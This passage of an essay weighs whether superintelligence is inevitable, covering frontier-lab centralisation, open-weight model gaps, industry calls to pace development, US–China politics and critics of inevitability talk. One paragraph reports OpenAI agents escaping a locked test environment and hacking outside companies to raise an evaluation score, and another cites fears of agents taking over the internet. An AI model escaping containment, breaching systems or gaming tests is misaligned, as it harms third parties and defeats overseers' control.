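Lovely argues that technology results from deliberate choices, and that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before. Borretti goes further, arguing that AI should be easier to restrain than most technologies, and he questions how something so centralized could be inevitable. By his count, only two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. The few people who can do the work move between the same employers. He adds that even North Korea could build a nuclear bomb, while the whole of Europe barely matters in AI.

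Governments can inspect a handful of companies with known addresses, and trust is easier in the stag hunt when there are few players. This is a strong argument against Vinge's view that no government can control the technology.

Borretti is less convincing when he says that these companies have "little political power" to oppose regulation. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares. A government that halted AI would therefore hurt many savers, regardless of the companies' lobbying. He also exaggerates when he calls nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere". Dozens of countries run reactors, so the example shows only that some countries can turn down a useful technology.

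Two is also too low a count of the companies that would have to stop. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best public closed models. Kimi is open-weight, which means anyone can download and run it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If only the two leading companies stopped tomorrow, others might match their public models by the spring.

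It is less clear what would happen after that, because followers have an easier job than leaders. They can see which methods worked, and some train on the leaders' output, a practice called distillation. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on distillation "on an industrial scale", though the company denies ever having sought a ban on open-weight models. With nobody to copy, followers would probably progress more slowly than they do now. The three-month gap also leaves out the stronger models that leading companies keep for their own use.

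Once people have copied an open-weight model onto thousands of computers, no government can recall it. If such a model reached human level, no one could undo that step. Training its successor would still take a large data centre, so a ban on large training runs could hold back superintelligence even if people could still download existing models, as long as the ban covered China as well as the United States.

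Any such ban would get harder to enforce with time. If the price of a training run fell as fast as Genewein and colleagues expect for a fixed AI workload, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1 million in five years, and there would be thousands of organisations to inspect. Enforcement would require continually tighter limits on computing power, or limits on publishing new methods to slow the fall in price. Borretti's argument from centralisation holds for perhaps the next few years, but it does not show that a ban could last a century.

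### The campaign to slow down

Until recently, most calls for a halt came from outside the leading companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. The statement was not binding, and the companies continued their work.

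By the summer of 2026 some of the companies were themselves asking for ways to slow development. In June Anthropic called for a mechanism for a globally coordinated pause. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw the call as a business strategy, since the company had just filed to sell shares to the public, and quoted one who said that "Elon Musk would never slow down." In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

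A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed, and by early August Willison counted 1,324 names. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. A company that wanted to race could therefore sign the letter without giving up much.

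Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Musk was among those who responded favourably, contrary to the sceptic's prediction.

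Amodei has never called for a halt to AI development, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. If that promise is sincere, Anthropic's part in the race is not inevitable, but nobody has tested the promise.

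*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. The plan from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, and power for the government to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

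Sacks has a point about motives, and Karpf makes a similar one from the opposite political direction. Karpf agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone develops it. The leader loses least from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. But a company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule would work, and a law written by Congress could slow the leader too.

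### Washington and Beijing

Trump has mostly chosen to press ahead with AI development. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither the president nor Congress was rushing to act. Two weeks later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event, Trump backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

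American officials and companies give fear of China as their main reason for not slowing down alone. Borretti replies that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and that neither government wants to destroy itself. This is a good reply if both governments think the danger is large, but in the example above, a government that put the chance of catastrophe below 7% would still prefer to race.

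China has supported international cooperation on AI in general terms. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2025 China proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. It has also pushed hard to spread AI through its economy, and its companies release the best open-weight models. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, along with steps to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help build the trust that a stag hunt requires, but it doesn't limit what either country may train.

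### What has slowed so far

AI development has slowed very little. The clearest example of a slowdown is OpenAI's two-week halt to training. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April, but a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic, which makes promises easier to check but doesn't by itself slow development. Growth in METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, has sped up.

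Amodei's proposed wait would probably not reverse that speedup. If each generation of models takes six months to build and no useful work happens during the wait, adding 60 to 90 days to every generation would cut the pace by a quarter to a third. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, as METR estimated, the company would still be moving at 1.3 to 1.5 times its old pace. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

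A delay of this size could make a prediction of *n*-inevitability false for some small *n*, but it wouldn't prevent superintelligence. The lack of a slowdown so far doesn't show that prevention is impossible, because no major government has yet ordered a halt and tried to enforce it. The companies have made requests and promises while continuing to train, and the American government has relied on a voluntary accord.

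## Who says it is inevitable, and why

The idea that machines are bound to overtake people predates the companies now trying to build such machines. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, trace it back to Henry Adams, who proposed his law of acceleration in 1904. In 1958 a colleague of the mathematician John von Neumann recalled him saying that technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Neither Adams nor von Neumann was talking specifically about AI.

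In 1983, Vernor Vinge became the first to claim in print that the Singularity was inevitable. He thought nobody could yet predict the process that would produce it, but he called this "not important". Ten years later he added the argument from competition, which can at least be tested against evidence about human behaviour.

Ray Kurzweil bases his case on a law of accelerating returns, which he extends back to the Big Bang so that the first chemical structures, life, brains and computers all lie on one curve of increasing order. He calls this increase in order the "purpose" of technological change and the Singularity our "destiny", and he expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe. Critics often accuse him of preaching a religion, and when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." If the universe did have this purpose, a war or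 a shortage of chips could only delay the Singularity. But someone has to choose which events go on the curve, and even a perfect fit to the past wouldn't show that the universe has a purpose.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom rejected both men's arguments and relied on expert surveys. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys reintroduced the same ideas, because many respondents already belonged to the community that held them.

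Some technology executives are again describing AI's future as certain. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman described a future that was both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote of an inevitable transformation in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Fisher and Severini find that the book sometimes treats exponential growth as inherent to technology and sometimes attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of the people in charge. Only the first explanation supports inevitability, because governments can change incentives.

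### Certainty and likelihood

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman and Suleyman, treat the transformation as certain, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, treat it as likely. Weak skeptics, such as Theodore Modis, will forecast the distant future but expect less dramatic change. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast that far ahead. Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

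Someone who distrusts all long-range forecasts can't be sure that human-level AI won't arrive, so their view isn't the opposite of strong transformationalism. Larson is an example, since he argues that nobody can predict an invention. Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, holds the opposite view. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". But he defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every area of thought, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

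Lindsay's main reason, borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland, is that computers "don't give a damn". He thinks this means they can't supply the goals and values that judgement, for example in war, depends on. He may be right, but a machine could still do a lot of intellectual work towards goals that people had given it. A probability near zero needs as much support as one near 100%, and Lindsay says he can't do justice to the underlying questions in a short essay.

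Executives don't always make clear whether they think human-level AI is inevitable. Lindsay quotes Altman as saying that "the takeoff has started", which is a claim about the present. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sounds more cautious when he says "If that all happens", but he is talking about AGI curing diseases and finding new energy sources, so the "if" doesn't clearly apply to whether AGI will arrive.

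Fisher and Severini think the two camps disagree mainly over three questions that technical knowledge can't settle:

1. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
2. How far ahead is it reasonable to predict technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stagnate?

They picture the third as a contest between innovations and the bottlenecks that hold them back. Progress accelerates if innovations grow faster and stagnates if bottlenecks do.

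They published this in January 2025, and there is now evidence on two of the questions. For anyone who judges intelligence by performance, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence on the first question. Estimates of the returns to research address the third question for AI software, but they disagree. The second question is the most philosophical, because no experiment can settle how much we can learn about the next twenty years from a curve that starts at the Big Bang.

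Fisher and Severini are right that the strong position has a heavy burden of proof. It requires certainty that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that the historical process will stay much the same, and that progress will be exponential. Someone who is 95% sure of each, and thinks they are independent, should be only 86% sure of all three. But the third requirement is too strict, because steady progress could also lead to human-level AI at a later date.

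### How common the belief is

Pollsters usually ask people whether they expect advanced AI, and none seem to have asked whether they consider it inevitable. The closest poll is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. It covered "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals across many tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best people at almost all of them. Of those who answered, 75% thought expert-level AI would be developed and 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%.

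The pollsters call this "perceived inevitability", but someone who thought superhuman AI was 60% likely could have given the same answer as someone who was certain of it. The 23% includes people who thought technical obstacles would get in the way, so it doesn't measure faith in governments. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and before answering, respondents read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have made superhuman AI seem more likely.

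Among people who scored high on a quiz about AI's current abilities, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those who scored low. However, the quiz partly tested whether people knew that AI could already do certain things, so anyone inclined to think highly of AI had an advantage. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 71% expected expert-level AI, slightly below average.

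Many people who expected expert-level AI still thought it was worth regulating. In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Since 75% expected expert-level AI, at least 48% must have held both views. A year later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view, and that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

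Resignation is easier to find in online comments. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, a report on a September 2025 reader poll, said most commenters thought it was already too late to delay superintelligence. Yet 46% of the 1,787 readers who voted wanted to stop AI development immediately, and another 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards existed. These readers chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, but the difference between the votes and the comments suggests that written opinions are a poor guide to how common fatalism is.

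### What critics think the claim is for

Several critics explain the talk of inevitability by who benefits from it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build AGI present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it, which helps them attract money and avoid democratic oversight. In his view, this also draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as software that tracks warehouse workers' every movement.

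He supports this with the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. These events are good evidence about who controls OpenAI, but we can infer very little from them about how capable AI will become.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concern about data centres' effect on the climate. He reasoned that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so AGI offers the best chance. This kind of argument can justify almost any harm or expense, because nobody has to explain how AGI would solve the problem. The institute adds that the promise of AGI keeps people investing in data centres, and that the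 term is vague enough to suit whoever uses it. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

Lindsay adds the military to the list of beneficiaries, because defence contractors can sell more weapons if officials fear that China or Russia will win a race to superintelligence. Like David Sacks, he suspects that established AI companies would gain from the safety rules they ask for. In Lindsay's view, visions of paradise and of apocalypse both help sell AI.

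### Motives and truth

These critics may be right about the motives, but a claim can be both profitable and true. A drug company makes money when doctors believe in its drug, which is a good reason to look for independent trials but not to conclude that the drug doesn't work. In AI, some of the evidence comes from outsiders. For example, independent mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they would have had good reason to announce an error.

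Adams, Good and Vinge had no AI company to promote, so commercial interest can't explain where the idea came from. It better explains why the idea gets so much attention now, though the simplest explanation is that AI has improved very quickly. Both probably contribute, and they can be separated by comparing company staff with people who have less at stake. Outside experts and superforecasters also think AGI is likely this century, but they are less confident than Anthropic's employees that it will arrive in the next few years.

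Skeptics have interests too. Larson has books to sell and is part of a lawsuit against an AI company. Fisher and Severini say that debates about AI need more philosophers and political theorists, a conclusion that suits them as political scientists. O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute want governments to concentrate on present harms, which is easier to argue for if AGI is a distraction. Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make someone wrong, and that applies equally to skeptics and the people they criticise.

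Several heads of AI companies have called for a slower pace, which fits poorly with the theory that these companies promote inevitability to avoid control. Asking for a slower pace makes sense only if somebody can choose the pace. Lindsay could reply that the leading companies expect to benefit from the rules. But if "nobody can stop us" and "please slow us down" are both strategies for power, it is hard to imagine what an executive could say that would count against the theory. The companies' conduct would be a better test, for example whether a company accepts a binding limit even if it loses money or its lead.

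The calls are also about speed, and people may be able to slow AI development without being able to stop it. Dario Amodei wants to pace development but opposes a halt. His position implies that people have some influence over AI, but it is compatible with superintelligence arriving eventually.

### Whether belief can fulfil itself

Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. O'Sullivan describes how this could happen. Investors fund AI because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies where they think the future is being built, and governments delay regulation because they don't want to handicap their own industry. The money and talent then produce better systems, which persuade more investors.

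Belief alone can also start a race. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than about 69% likely to do the same. Suppose it puts the chance at 75%, then hears so much about an unstoppable race that it lowers its estimate to 60%. It should now race, even though neither the technology nor the danger has changed, and once its rival notices, the rival should race too.

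But enthusiasm and competition don't guarantee that a method will work. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in AI. The programme had committed supporters, public money and a feared rival in Japan, yet the AI Now Institute describes it as a universally acknowledged failure. Accounts of why it failed differ.

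A self-fulfilling prophecy is also a poor example of inevitability. A healthy bank can fail because its depositors expect it to and all withdraw their money at once. Governments prevent most bank runs by insuring deposits, which removes the reason to panic. Similarly, if companies would build AGI only because they expect each other to, a credible agreement that changed those expectations could prevent it.

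Larson thinks the belief has the opposite effect. In his 2021 book he argued that the myth of inevitable success discourages invention, because people who think they already know the path extend existing methods instead of looking for new ideas. One project he criticized was the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years, but the project ended in 2023 without one. O'Sullivan similarly complains that researchers who might have explored other kinds of AI have gone to work on larger language models.

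Belief in inevitability could therefore bring human-level AI closer or delay it. Concentrating money on present methods saves time if they are enough, but could leave too few people looking for a new principle if one is needed. The evidence since 2021 favours the first possibility, since systems built with the methods Larson distrusted have answered his own test questions. Developers' confidence also hasn't stopped them inventing new techniques, such as training models to reason. Larson could still be right that this confidence has kept a better approach from being developed, but his case would be much stronger if he could point to a promising one that failed for lack of money.
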